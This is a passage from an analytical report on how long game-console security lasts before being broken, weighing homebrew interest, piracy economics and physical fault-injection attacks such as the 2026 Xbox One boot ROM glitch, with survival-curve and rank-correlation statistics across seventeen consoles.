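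People who only wanted free games would have had no reason to do any of this. But the two camps overlapped. Schaefer's *Modchips*, a study of the trade, found that an Austrian member of the modchip maker SmartXX also contributed to the Xbox Linux Project. One of Steil's critics claimed that an early Xbox hack had circulated privately as a tool for playing copied games before its makers re-released it as a Linux loader.

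fail0verflow repeated Steil's thesis in 2013 in a form that can be checked. In fail0verflow's *The future of console homebrew (and a shot of Espresso)*, a member of the group wrote that hackers had first broken every console after the PlayStation 2 to run homebrew, with piracy arriving only later. He excluded attacks on disc drives. With that exclusion, the record mostly supports him, and it continued to do so on the Vita, the PlayStation 4 and the Switch. The clearest exception came that same summer, when the Gateway card, a commercial product that played copied games, made the first system break on the 3DS. Without the exclusion he is wrong about two of the best-selling consoles of the period, because owners of the Wii and the Xbox 360 were playing copied discs before anyone ran unapproved code with full control.

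### The Wii U, broken in a month and left alone

The strongest evidence that interest matters comes from the time between finding a break and publishing it. According to the same 2013 post, the group had passed most of the milestones for hacking the Wii U within about 30 days of launch. The remaining work was tedious: documenting the hardware, finding an exploit that survives a restart, and building the tools other programmers would need.

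By the writer's count, 31 trusted people, most of them well known in the homebrew community, had access to the group's work on the Wii U, but none of them started a homebrew platform because nobody wanted to. The group waited until December 2013 to explain its methods, so most of the 13 months recorded for the Wii U was a delay in publishing.

The writer gave several reasons for this. In 2006 few people had a computer connected to their television, so a hacked Wii was an attractive way to get one. By 2013 a $25 Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer sold without locks, was about as powerful as the Wii and cost a tenth of the Wii's launch price. The Wii U was also selling badly. Publishing carried legal risk, since the group's PlayStation 3 work had drawn it into a lawsuit. That work had also led to a great deal of piracy and almost no homebrew.

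The Entertainment Software Association had made a similar point a year earlier for the opposite purpose. It counted 4,719 systems on which people could legally install Linux and argued that computing power was getting so cheap that nobody needed to hack a console for it. Demand for homebrew is probably shrinking, since both the industry and the hackers say it is.

If homebrew drove the hackers, that should have made later consoles last longer. The post predicted this, dismissing the coming PlayStation 4 and Xbox One as "glorified PCs". Yet fail0verflow had Linux running on the PlayStation 4 two years later and on the Switch in 2018. Its members evidently still enjoyed the work, even though a far cheaper computer would have run Linux just as well. fail0verflow also reported that several people had independently found the same boot ROM flaw in the Switch, so plenty of people were looking.

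### Finding a break and repeating it

The economic form of this view treats hacking as an investment with costs and returns. The cost of finding a break the first time (the discovery cost) should be distinguished from the cost of repeating it on each additional console (the replication cost).

A skilled person can sometimes discover a weakness cheaply. Andrew Huang's extraction of the Xbox's secret boot ROM is a disputed example. One of Steil's critics said that Huang had used expensive university equipment. Another commenter, who remembered Huang's conference talk, said that the equipment cost under $200 and that Huang destroyed one console. Either way, the work depended mostly on Huang's time and ability.

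Former modchip makers told Schaefer that preparing a chip for production could cost up to $50,000. Development and manufacture could come to $25 a chip, which the makers sold for $28. One producer sold between 300,000 and 400,000 chips for the original Xbox, an estimated 35% of the market. At $3 a chip, its profit would be roughly $0.9 million to $1.2 million. Shops received most of what customers paid.

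These numbers suggest why hobbyists usually get there first. A firm should pay for a search only if

p × N × (s − u) > D

where p is the chance that the search succeeds, N the number of chips it expects to sell, s the selling price, u the cost of each chip and D the cost of the search. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the chance of success is one in five. The producer above could then justify spending at most about $180,000 to $240,000, with an 80% chance of losing it all. Once a hobbyist has published a working method, p is close to 1 and D is close to zero. One of Steil's defenders put this point simply: nobody invests without knowing the outcome, and it is different once something has proved hackable.

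Firms that did pay for a discovery had trouble keeping the profits because copyists, often in Asia, cloned successful modchips. Like the console makers, the modchip makers had to protect their products from copying, so they encrypted their chips and put holograms on the packaging.

According to 3mdeb's notes on Tony Chen's talk, Microsoft wanted hacking an Xbox One to cost each owner more than the price of ten games, or about $600. That was $100 more than the console's launch price and more than twenty times the price of an original Xbox modchip. Whether $600 would deter a pirate depends on how many games they want. The average respondent in Schulz and Wagner's survey had about 40 copied games, worth $2,400 at Microsoft's figure of $60 each, although few people would have bought that many at full price.

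Microsoft's $600 target does not prevent discovery, because a researcher may be willing to spend far more than that on a single console. 3mdeb reports Chen's description of a group that bought several Xboxes, stripped the chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable its protections. By that account, the group had already succeeded at great expense, but the result was no use to ordinary owners, who would have had to drill their own chips. By contrast, anyone can download a software exploit for free, so Microsoft could meet its target only if software flaws stayed rare or if it repaired them quickly enough that few people could use them.

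Quick repairs also change when hackers publish. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that if an exploit will stop working within weeks, whoever holds it has good reason to keep it secret until the maker stops updating the console. If hackers wait, recorded times to first break overstate how long the security held, especially on consoles that get frequent updates.

Console makers now also pay people to report flaws privately. In 2016 Nintendo began paying up to $20,000 for a reported flaw. Microsoft and Sony opened public reward programmes for their consoles in 2020, with Sony offering $50,000 or more for critical flaws in the PlayStation 4. These rewards are far smaller than what a successful modchip earned, but they are legal and the finder doesn't have to manufacture anything. They keep a flaw private only if the finder is paid. Jordy was not paid and published the PlayStation 5 flaws instead.

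### Prices, sales and the number of hackers

If returns decide how hard people try, popular consoles should attract more attackers than unpopular ones. The table gives each console's rounded American launch price and worldwide sales. Most of the sales figures come from the makers. The figures for the Vita, Xbox One and Xbox Series are outside estimates, because Sony has never published a total for the Vita and Microsoft stopped publishing totals during the Xbox One's life.

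| Console | Launch price in the US | Units sold | System break |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | $300 | about 160 million | 3½ years at most |
| GameCube | $200 | 22 million | about 16 months |
| Xbox | $300 | 24 million | 7–9 months |
| Nintendo DS | $150 | 154 million | 6–8 months |
| PSP | $250 | about 80 million | 5 months |
| Xbox 360 | $300–400 | at least 84 million | 13 months |
| PlayStation 3 | $500–600 | 87 million | 3 years 2 months |
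| Wii | $250 | 102 million | 14 months |
| Nintendo 3DS | $250 | 76 million | about 2½ years |
| PlayStation Vita | $250–300 | 10–16 million (estimate) | 4 years 7 months |
| Wii U | $300–350 | 14 million | 13 months |
| PlayStation 4 | $400 | 117 million | 2 years 1½ months |
| Xbox One | $500 | 50–60 million (estimate) | 12 years 4 months |
| Nintendo Switch | $300 | over 150 million | about 10 months |
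| Xbox Series X and S | $300–500 | about 30 million (estimate) | none in 6 years |
| PlayStation 5 | $400–500 | over 80 million | 1 year 11 months |
| Switch 2 | $450 | over 10 million in its first four months | none in 18 months |

Lifetime sales are a poor measure of what attackers expected, because most units were sold after the break. Hacking may also increase sales. Schaefer, citing Schulz and Wagner, reports that being able to modify the Xbox was a crucial factor in people's decision to buy one.

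A console's launch price matters mostly in comparison with what else the money would buy. The original Xbox cost less than a PC of similar performance, which made it worth hacking as a computer. The PlayStation 3 was expensive for a console but cheap for its processing power. According to a Hacker News commenter, the US Department of Defense linked 1,760 of them into a supercomputer in 2010. The price of games sets the return on piracy. New home console games went from about $50 in the early 2000s to $60 on the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3, and to $70 on the PlayStation 5, so the return from copying them changed much less than the time to first break did.

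Direct counts of hackers are scarce, and each of them counts something different:

- **Wii:** the Homebrew Channel's 1 million users in 2010 were about 1.4% of the 73 million owners at the time.
- **Original Xbox:** if 300,000 to 400,000 chips were 35% of the market, makers sold roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million in all, enough for about 4% of the consoles.
- **Xbox 360:** Schaefer reports that Microsoft banned 600,000 consoles from its online service in 2009. Owners who kept their modified consoles offline would not be among them.
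- **PlayStation 3:** Hotz's "100000+" Linux users would have been about 0.3% of owners at the time, but this was only his guess.
- **Wii U:** 31 people had access to a nearly complete break and did not use it.

The first four counts measure demand for a finished hack. The first break depends on a much smaller group, perhaps a few dozen people for each console, and one person's decision to start or stop can change the date by years. Hotz left a donated PlayStation 3 alone for about a year and then broke it in five weeks. Ryan Miceli set the Xbox 360's hypervisor aside for more than a decade. Sales figures are unlikely to predict decisions like these.

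### Was the Xbox One simply uninteresting?

The two views compete most directly over the Xbox One, because Microsoft changed attackers' incentives as well as the console's design. The developer mode it opened in 2016 let owners run emulators for older consoles. According to a commenter on Hacker News, a Microsoft developer said in a talk on console security that the mode was meant to deter hacking. The reported plan, which is almost exactly what Steil advised, was to give homebrew enthusiasts what they wanted so that pirates would lose their most skilled allies.

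Developer mode was more restrictive than Linux on the early PlayStation 3. Commenters in the same discussion complained that it gave programs less memory, required proof of identity and was unavailable on consoles Microsoft had banned. They remembered paying fees of $20 or $100, though Microsoft no longer charges. Still, developer mode allowed most of what people had done with a hacked original Xbox. The homebrew media player that nearly every respondent to the 2005 survey had installed is now in Microsoft's store as Kodi.

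Pirates had less to gain too, because most Xbox One games also came out on PC, often in better quality, and could be copied there without hacking a console. One commenter could name only *Halo 5* and a few other games that a pirate would still need the console to play. Another concluded that the console's best protection was that nobody cared enough about it to hack it.

Someone else in the discussion replied that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 very much wanted to break the Xbox One, and that "they were just outgunned". No one has published a count of failed attempts, so neither claim can be checked directly. But the dates are a problem for the first claim. Microsoft opened developer mode more than two years after launch, when the Xbox One had already gone unbroken for about as long as the PlayStation 4 did, so developer mode could not have protected it during that time.

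Microsoft's earlier experience also counts against the idea that an official outlet for hobbyists is enough to prevent hacks. In December 2006 it began letting hobbyists make Xbox 360 games with free tools, and more than 2,000 such games were on sale by 2012, according to the Entertainment Software Association. Hackers still released the JTAG hack in 2009 and the reset glitch in 2011. A supporter of Steil's view could answer that the tools allowed games but not Linux or emulators, which the people he had in mind wanted.

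The final break is hard to explain by returns. Markus Gaasedelen attacked the 2013 model when it was more than twelve years old, had two successors, and had few games that people could not play elsewhere. A modchip seller would have had little reason to fund the work.

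## The view that physical access defeats every lock in the end

A third view is that physical access is eventually enough to break a console's security, even if the design is good and few people want to break it. Whoever has the machine at home can disturb its power supply, clock or memory until a security check fails, and can keep trying for as long as they like. On this view, better design can delay a break but not prevent it.

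Microsoft published a version of this idea for ordinary computers in its "Ten Immutable Laws of Security". *Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of slides by a Microsoft security manager, reproduces the laws. The third is that a computer is no longer yours once a "bad guy" has unrestricted physical access to it. On a console, the "bad guy" is the customer, who always has that access. Weston wrote that Microsoft aspired to do more and listed the Xbox One X's protection against glitching among the company's hardware defences. But the promise he proposed for Windows covers only attackers with "casual" physical access.

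Trent (2019) took the view furthest in *The Power of Physical Access*, a talk at the Kernelcon security conference. In the abstract, Trent claimed that anti-piracy measures on consoles will always fail, and that people with little or no funding can defeat them "in the blink of an eye". When Trent spoke in April 2019, the Xbox One had gone more than five years without being broken. His main example, the Switch, fits the view only partly. Attackers broke its boot ROM through a programming error in a USB recovery mode, so they needed the console in their hands but did not have to interfere with its electronics.

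After the Xbox One's security was broken, one Hacker News commenter argued that console makers are at a disadvantage because they can spend only what a mass-market product justifies, while hobbyists do not have to justify their time to anyone. A maker that predicts a dozen unusual attacks can still be beaten by one it did not predict.

Another commenter gave the counterexample of a message encrypted with a random key that was later destroyed, which nobody can read however long they hold it. A console differs because it has to decrypt its games to play them, so its owner has physical access to the keys and the circuits that use them. The view therefore applies to devices that must decrypt their own contents, not to everything a person can hold.

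The words "in the end" make the view hard to test, because a console that nobody has broken may still be broken later. The view becomes testable only when its supporters say how soon a console will be broken, or at what cost.

### How a glitch gets past a check

A processor works in steps set by a clock, and its transistors have to finish switching before the next tick. If the supply voltage drops briefly, they switch too slowly, and the processor may store a 0 where there should be a 1. In *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, a hobbyist's account of trying to repeat the Xbox One attack, Torus explains that the drop has to be deep enough to cause such errors but too short to shut the chip down.

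If the wrong bit belongs to an instruction, the processor carries out a different one, often harmless, and in effect skips the original. A signature check typically ends with an instruction to halt if the signature is wrong. If a glitch causes that instruction to be skipped, the processor starts the forged program. This can happen even if the code has no mistakes, because the error occurs while the processor is running it.

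Attackers can cause similar errors in other ways. An extra clock tick leaves the transistors too little time to finish switching. A very short pulse on the reset line can clear some of the processor's internal values without restarting it, and on the Xbox 360 this made the console treat two different hashes as matching. On the PlayStation 3, George Hotz disturbed the connection to memory so that a change the hypervisor had ordered never reached memory.

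Glitches can also turn a harmless design choice into a weakness. yifan.lu's *Glitching a $20k Piece of History* (2019) describes an example in the PlayStation Vita. Sony's start-up code loaded the next stage into the part of memory from which the security processor reads instructions after an error. This was normally safe because nothing in the code could cause such an error. But a glitch can corrupt an ordinary instruction into one that does, and the processor then runs whatever is in that memory.

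Fault injection is much older than these consoles. Hackers were disturbing the clocks of satellite TV cards in the 1990s. Many chips detect low voltage, but mainly to prevent malfunctions when the power supply is weak. Another Hacker News commenter explained that the components that smooth the supply keep such detectors from registering very short dips.

### Why attackers want the boot ROM

Markus Gaasedelen, who broke the Xbox One in 2026, told his audience that he cared about only one of its layers, the boot ROM. Pure Xbox quotes his reason: "if we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything."

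The boot ROM runs first, so whoever controls it can change each later stage before that stage checks anything. According to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, Tony Chen of Microsoft said a boot ROM bug was the only software mistake the company could not recover from, because no update can replace that code.

Microsoft therefore worked hard to keep the boot ROM free of bugs. According to a Hacker News commenter's summary of the talk, the company's own engineers wrote all of the code and it never leaked, so someone had to photograph the chip under an electron microscope and convert the images into bits. Even then, the commenter wrote, the code was little help to attackers because it had no bugs, which meant they had to cause faults themselves.

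### The consoles that fell to fault injection

Fault injection produced a public break on six consoles.

| Console | What the attackers disturbed | Time from launch | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | Memory connection | 3 years 2 months | First code and system break |
| Nintendo Switch, revised models | Processor voltage | Over 3 years, or about 1 year after the revised models went on sale | A way into consoles without the 2018 boot ROM flaw |
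| Xbox 360 | Reset line | 5 years 9 months | The first method that updates could not block |
| PlayStation Vita | Security processor's voltage | 7 years | Root break |
| Wii U | Reset line, while the console read its fuses | 11 years at most | Root break |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | Processor voltage | 12 years 4 months | System break and root break |

Fifteen of the consoles covered here have had a system break. Fault injection produced the first break on only two of them, the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One. On the other thirteen, attackers found a software flaw or a simpler hardware trick sooner. So fault injection rarely determines the time to first break, though it may defeat the same console years later.

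The two exceptions are also among the consoles that lasted longest, which suggests that people turn to glitching when software attacks fail. On the PlayStation 3, hackers had been attacking the hypervisor from Linux for years before Hotz tried glitching the memory.

Physical access includes more than glitching. Andrew Huang read the original Xbox's key from a connection on the circuit board, and the Wii's hackers used tweezers to reach memory that should have been off limits. If these attacks count, the view explains more of the consoles launched up to 2006. It does not explain the system breaks of the PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5, which came through software.

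### What the Xbox One attack took

The Xbox One is the best test of the view because Microsoft knew how the Xbox 360 had fallen and designed the new console to resist the same kind of attack. The CyberSec Guru describes the defences that Gaasedelen met:

- **No easy way in.** The console had no reset pin that an attacker could use, and no way to slow down the clock to make the timing easier.
- **No view of progress.** It had no working debug ports. Microsoft had also used fuses to switch off the status codes, which are numbers a processor sends out during start-up to show how far it has got.
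- **Random delays.** The boot ROM paused 37 times for unpredictable periods. About 150,000 of the 300,000 or so instructions it ran were pauses, so the right moment for a glitch moved every time the console started.
- **Memory protection.** Each part of the boot ROM's work could use only the memory it needed. An attacker who hijacked the part that reads flash storage could not reach anything else.
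- **Checkpoints.** The boot ROM kept a running record of its steps at 13 points and reset the console if one was missing.

Gaasedelen began in early 2024. He was known for his work on the original Xbox but had never glitched hardware. He could not observe the processor directly, so he learned to follow it through its power use and other faint electrical signals. An early glitch restored the status codes. This proved that he could disturb the processor and let him see how far each start-up got.

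He then took control while the boot ROM was copying data from flash storage, but the memory protection confined him to one small region. He therefore needed two glitches in the same start-up, one to stop the processor from switching the protection on and then the one during copying. Removing the protection changed the timing of the copying glitch, so he had to search for the right moment again. The repeated restarts wore out several of the console's storage chips.

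Semiconductor Engineering puts the success rate of each glitch at about 1%. The chance that both work in the same attempt is

p = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. The average number of attempts needed is 1/p, which is 10,000. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That comes to about 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000.

These odds would be hopeless for a person pressing a power button, but a small circuit can restart the console automatically. Assuming one attempt a second, success would take 2 hours 47 minutes on average. The CyberSec Guru reports that the finished attack works in 1 to 30 minutes. That range fits an average of about 10 minutes, since chance would then put roughly one wait in ten under a minute and one in twenty over half an hour. To average 10 minutes, the circuit would have to make about 17 attempts a second at the original odds.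 At one attempt a second, each glitch would have to succeed about 4% of the time. So the finished attack is faster than one attempt a second, more accurate than the published odds, or both.

Finding the right settings took far more attempts. Semiconductor Engineering gives a range from about 100,000 restarts to millions. At one restart per second, 100,000 take 28 hours and 3 million take five weeks. Running the attempts was therefore probably a small part of a two-year project, most of which went into learning what to aim at and how to tell when a glitch had worked.

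An attack that needs two glitches takes far longer if the attacker can't see when one of them has worked, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each glitch could belong at any of 1,000 moments and works 1% of the time at the right one. If the attacker can see when a single glitch works, testing each moment 100 times takes 100,000 attempts, or a little over a day at one a second, and has a good chance of finding the right moment. If the attacker sees nothing unless both glitches work, there are a million pairs of moments to test, and each needs about 10,000 attempts. That makes 10 billion attempts, or more than 300 years.

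Microsoft meant its defences to stop attackers from telling partial success from failure. Gaasedelen got around this by finding signals that Microsoft had failed to hide. He also used AI extensively to write emulators of the boot ROM, which let him simulate attacks before trying them on a console.

Hacker News commenters disagreed about why the console was not broken sooner. One wrote that the measuring equipment of 2013 would have been good enough. If so, the date depended largely on when a capable person was willing to spend two years on the problem. Another wrote that research students had studied the console since its release, in which case others may have tried and failed.

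### What Microsoft and Nintendo changed in later chips

Gaasedelen said his attack applies only to the original 2013 model, according to KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked*. The CyberSec Guru states that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on "glitch monitors", circuits that detect sudden voltage drops. According to a Hacker News commenter, the early consoles already contained some of this protection, but Microsoft had not finished debugging it at launch. The original model stayed on sale until 2016, so some consoles that look the same from outside as the earliest ones may have working monitors. Accounts of the attack do not say whether it works on those.

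Microsoft later split the work of resetting the chip and checking security between two processor cores. Weston's slides confirm that the Xbox One X, released in 2017, had protection against glitches.

Another countermeasure is lockstep, in which two cores run the same instructions and the chip halts if their results differ. If a glitch has a 1% chance of causing the wanted error in one core, and errors in the two cores are independent, the chance of the same error in both is 1 in 10,000. An attack that needed two such glitches would work once in 100 million attempts. At one attempt a second, that would take about three years on average, compared with less than three hours without lockstep.

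In practice the errors are correlated, because the same voltage dip reaches both cores. One commenter suggested running one core a few steps behind the other, so that a dip would affect them at different instructions. An attacker might also target the circuit that compares the results.

Gaasedelen sees a similar weakness in the monitors. The processor has to determine during start-up whether the monitors are on, and a glitch might change the result. He has no plans to try this, and nobody has publicly tested the idea on a later Xbox. The Xbox One S may have lasted so long partly because the only person known to have broken its predecessor's security is not working on it.

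The Switch 2 also uses lockstep, according to a commenter on Hacker News. Another predicted that the console would remain uncracked until 2035, citing its processor's resistance to glitches and its very small kernel. Seven months after the Xbox One talk, ns2jb ran unapproved code on the Switch 2 through two software flaws. The kernel has held so far, but the attack shows a limit of hardware protection, since lockstep has no effect when the processor runs faulty code correctly.

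### Whether a late break matters

Microsoft's defenders reply that a lock does not have to last forever. When a Hacker News commenter wrote that physical access means "game over", another answered that this was a strange way to describe an attack that took more than a decade. A third pointed out that even the weakest version of the Xbox One's security had lasted almost twice as long as the product was on the market. Microsoft had replaced the vulnerable model in 2016 and stopped making the console at the end of 2020, after seven years, so there was little revenue left to protect by March 2026.

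This reply is convincing for the Xbox One but not for every console in the table. Hotz's attack, the reset glitch and the modchips for the revised Switch all arrived while those consoles were still on sale. The reset glitch came more than four years before Microsoft stopped making the Xbox 360. The Vita's root break came only months before Sony ended production, and the Wii U's came about six years after Nintendo ended production.

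The reply also depends on the lock protecting something that loses value with time, which for Microsoft was income from games. For Gaasedelen, opening the console became more valuable as the machines aged. The CyberSec Guru explains that each Xbox One's disc drive works only with its own circuit board, so the attack could let owners replace a failed drive. The attack could also revive consoles with corrupted storage and help archivists preserve games after the online shops close.

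Another reply is that a hardware attack spreads slowly because someone has to repeat it on every console. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* goes further, stating that Gaasedelen's attack "cannot be mass-replicated".

Torus's experience supports this in part. Torus began trying to reproduce the attack after the recording of the talk came out in March 2026 and worked on it more or less continuously. Its blog post reports success with only the glitch that restores the status codes, which was just the start of Gaasedelen's work. A mislabelled component delayed the work by a week or two, and the best timing seemed to shift with temperature. Torus had help from leaked diagrams of the circuit board even for this partial result.

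A software exploit spreads differently. Parker reported in *A New PS5 Jailbreak May Have Just Opened The Floodgates To Piracy* (29 September 2026) that the Relapse jailbreak worked on PlayStation 5 consoles with July's firmware. According to people who had installed it, it ran games as recent as *Marvel's Wolverine*.

But a hardware attack is much easier to repeat than to discover. According to The CyberSec Guru, most of the wires in Gaasedelen's photographs were for observing the processor. The finished attack needs a cheap microcontroller, three or four soldered wires, a simple switching circuit and the removal of a few parts. The site expects that other people could cut the wait to a few seconds. The parts would cost far less than the $600 that Microsoft wanted an attack to cost each owner, so labour and skill are the main remaining obstacles.

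A modchip would remove much of that obstacle, as modchips did on the Xbox 360 and the revised Switch, so TweakTown's claim is too strong. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion thought a modchip unlikely because selling one would break the American law against tools for getting past copy protection, and because it would work only on the 2013 consoles. Another commenter replied that a friend had run a side business installing modchips in the original Xbox when that law was already in force.

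## Which explanation the record supports

Security on Microsoft's last two consoles has lasted much longer than luck alone could plausibly explain. The dates don't show how much of this is due to Microsoft's engineering and how much to hackers having little reason to attack. But the time that successful attacks took, once someone had started, suggests that both mattered a great deal.

The statistics below are this report's own calculations from the system-break dates in the two tables of consoles by launch year. Where a table gives a range, they use the midpoint, so the original Xbox counts as 8 months and the Nintendo DS as 7.

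### A survival curve for seventeen consoles

Fifteen of the seventeen consoles have had a system break, after a median of 16 months. That median is too low for the whole group because it leaves out the Switch 2 and the Xbox Series, which have lasted 18 and 73 months so far without one. Counting them as broken today would also be wrong, since nobody knows how much longer they will last.

The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958, handles this problem. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates S(t), the share of consoles still unbroken at age t:

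S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one factor for each age up to t at which a break happened. In each factor, d is the number of consoles broken at that age and n is the number that reached that age unbroken. A console that nobody has broken counts towards n up to its present age, then drops out without lowering the curve.

The PSP was broken first, at 5 months, when all seventeen consoles were still unbroken, so the curve drops to 1 − 1/17, or 0.94. The DS was broken at 7 months as one of the remaining sixteen, which gives 0.94 × 15/16 = 0.88. The original Xbox followed at 8 months, giving 0.88 × 14/15 = 0.82. The Xbox 360 and the Wii U were both broken at 13 months, so that step multiplies the curve by 11/13. Leaving out the Switch 2 changes the curve after 18 months, because the PlayStation 5 then counts as one of eight consoles instead of one of nine, and its break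 lowers the curve slightly more.

| Age in months | What happened | Unbroken until then | Curve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | PSP broken | 17 | 0.94 |
| 7 | Nintendo DS broken | 16 | 0.88 |
| 8 | Xbox broken | 15 | 0.82 |
| 10 | Nintendo Switch broken | 14 | 0.76 |
| 13 | Xbox 360 and Wii U broken | 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | Wii broken | 11 | 0.59 |
| 16 | GameCube broken | 10 | 0.53 |
| 18 | Switch 2 drops out unbroken | 9 | 0.53 |
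| 23 | PlayStation 5 broken | 8 | 0.46 |
| 25½ | PlayStation 4 broken | 7 | 0.40 |
| 30 | Nintendo 3DS broken | 6 | 0.33 |
| 38 | PlayStation 3 broken | 5 | 0.26 |
| 42 | PlayStation 2 broken | 4 | 0.20 |
| 55 | PlayStation Vita broken | 3 | 0.13 |
| 73 | Xbox Series drops out unbroken | 2 | 0.13 |
| 148 | Xbox One broken | 1 | 0 |

The median is 23 months, the age at which the curve first reaches one half or less. This figure is rough because there are so few consoles. Greenwood's formula gives the curve's standard error as S × √(sum of d/(n(n − d))). The curve stays within 1.96 standard errors of one half from 13 months to just before 38 months, so a 95% range for the median is about one to three years.

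Classifying one console differently can also move the median, which is 23 months, by half a year. If ns2jb, the Switch 2 jailbreak of October 2026, counted as a system break, the median would be 16½ months. The PlayStation 2's figure is only an upper limit, and if somebody took over its system within its first year, the median would be 16 months. The median stays at 23 months if the Wii U is dated by its private break, about a month after launch, because the Wii U falls in the early half either way. It also stays the same if Collateral Damage, the 2024 exploit for the Xbox apps' virtual machine, counts as a system break.

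The method assumes that a console still unbroken today has the same chance of being broken later as the others had at its age. That is doubtful for the Switch 2, which has stronger defences than most earlier consoles had at 18 months, but whose attackers can now use AI agents to search for flaws.

### Root breaks take much longer

The same method works for root breaks, except on the PlayStation 2, GameCube and DS, where a root break has no clear date or meaning. Nine of the other fourteen consoles have had a root break.

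| Age | No system break yet | No root break yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% | 86% |
| 2 years | 46% | 79% |
| 3 years | 33% | 71% |
| 5 years | 13% | 63% |
| 10 years | 13% | 44% |

The median time to a root break is 7 years, more than three times the median for a system break. It would be 5 years and 10 months if the Xbox 360's reset glitch counted as a root break. For practical breaks, the median is between 2½ and 2¾ years, depending on when chips that let the GameCube play copied games first went on sale. The claim that console security lasts about two years is therefore true only of kernels, which the maker can usually repair.

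Fault injection produced three of the nine root breaks, those of the Vita, the Wii U and the Xbox One. These also took the longest, at 7, about 11 and 12 years after launch. This supports a limited form of the view that attackers with physical access to a console eventually break it. Where a boot ROM had an ordinary programming mistake, or Sony or Nintendo had mishandled its signatures, attackers found the flaw within six years, and they used fault injection to break the rest.

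The record also supports the broader claim that every console is eventually broken, since all fourteen consoles launched before 2020 have had a system break. But this is partly because the count treats all models of a console as one. The Xbox One's break covers only the 2013 model, and nobody has publicly broken the models that replaced it in 2016 and 2017.

### Whether luck could explain the Xbox One

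Some console has to last longest, so a long record may mean only that its owners happened to miss the flaws. The other consoles give an idea of how likely that is. Excluding the Xbox One and the Xbox Series, fifteen consoles went a combined 26½ years unbroken, counting the Switch 2 up to now. The other fourteen were all broken, a rate of about 0.53 breaks per console per year.

If the Xbox One had faced the same constant risk, its chance of lasting 12 years and 4 months would have been

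e^(−0.53 × 12.33) ≈ 0.0015

or about 1 in 700. Since it was singled out for being the longest-lived of seventeen, the fair question is how often any of the seventeen would last so long, which is about 1 in 40. The Xbox Series would have had a 4% chance of reaching its present age. Two such results from the same maker are very unlikely to be chance. The calculation can't tell whether these consoles were harder to break or attracted fewer attempts, because either would lower the yearly risk.

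### What goes with a longer time

When Michael Steil presented his table at the Chaos Communication Congress in 2010, he told the audience that "correlation is not causation" but that he had good statistics to back up his argument. He did not calculate a correlation. Spearman's formula does this with ranks instead of raw numbers, so that one extreme value like the Xbox One's does not dominate:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

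For each console, d is the difference between its rank by time and its rank by the other quantity, such as price. Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and n is the number of consoles. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Tied consoles each get the average of their ranks, and the figures below include the usual small correction for ties.

The calculation covers sixteen consoles and leaves out the Switch 2, whose final rank could be anything from ninth to last. The Xbox Series ranks second by time because it has outlasted every console except the Xbox One. With sixteen consoles, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.50, positive or negative, less than 5% of the time.

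| Time to a system break compared with | Consoles | Correlation | Needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | 16 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Units sold | 16 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| Launch price | 16 | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Security features, as bushing and colleagues counted them | 4 | 0.63 | impossible with 4 |
| Protections listed in *Playstation 3 Hacking* | 7 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

**Units sold.** The squared rank differences add up to 783.5, so ρ = 1 − 4,701/4,080 = −0.15. Consoles that sold more tended to be broken slightly sooner, as the interest view predicts, but a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance.

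Whether launch price appears to explain how long a console's security lasted depends on two seemingly minor choices, which version's price to use and whether to convert all prices to the same year's dollars. Many consoles came in a cheaper and a more expensive version. The correlation between price and time to first break is 0.42 with the cheaper versions' prices and 0.53, which passes the threshold, with the more expensive versions' prices. Digital Trends, Nintendo Life and RetroNews all publish prices adjusted for inflation, but not to the same year. Converting everything to 2020 dollars gives 0.23 for the cheaper versions and 0.50, right on the threshold, for the more expensive ones. Testing only one of these four combinations could give a clear answer that another would contradict.

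Most of the relation between price and time to first break seems to come from a difference between companies. Nintendo's consoles had the lowest prices and tended to be broken soonest. Four of its seven were broken within 14 months, while four of Sony's six lasted more than 25 months. Within each company's consoles, the correlation between price and time is about zero, so there is no sign that a higher price protects a console.

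**Launch date.** In 2010 Steil wrote that devices were getting hacked more quickly, probably because more people had become interested in hacking. Consoles launched since then have lasted longer. The median time to first break is 30 months for the nine launched since 2011, compared with 13 months for the eight launched from 2000 to 2006. In a log-rank test, which compares two survival curves, a gap this large would arise by chance just under 5% of the time. The correlation between launch date and time to first break is a modest 0.35 because the Switch and the PlayStation 5 are recent and were broken fairly early.

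Security designs improved over the period, demand for homebrew shrank, and frequent updates gave hackers a reason to keep their exploits private. Each of these changes would make later consoles appear to last longer, so even a firm relation between launch date and time to first break would not help to choose between the explanations.

**Security features.** Even a perfect ranking of bushing and colleagues' four consoles would arise by chance one time in twelve. Steil's table allows a slightly larger test because it lists the protections of seven consoles. Counted separately, the GameCube and Wii have one each, the DS and PSP two each, the Xbox three, and the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 seven each. The correlation between these counts and the times Steil gave is 0.56, or 0.82 without the GameCube and PlayStation 3, his two exceptions. With so few consoles, neither correlation is high enough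 to rule out chance.

With the system-break dates used here, the correlation falls from 0.56 to 0.06. The main reason is the Wii, which Steil listed with one protection and a break after one month, while this report dates the break to 14 months after launch. The correlation that *Playstation 3 Hacking* called "pretty clear" depended a good deal on what its author counted as a hack.

The 3DS lasted 2½ years and the Vita 4½, longer than most home consoles. This counts against another claim Steil made to the 2010 audience, that smaller devices had weaker security because security was harder to fit into them. The claim was reasonable when the handhelds were the DS and the PSP.

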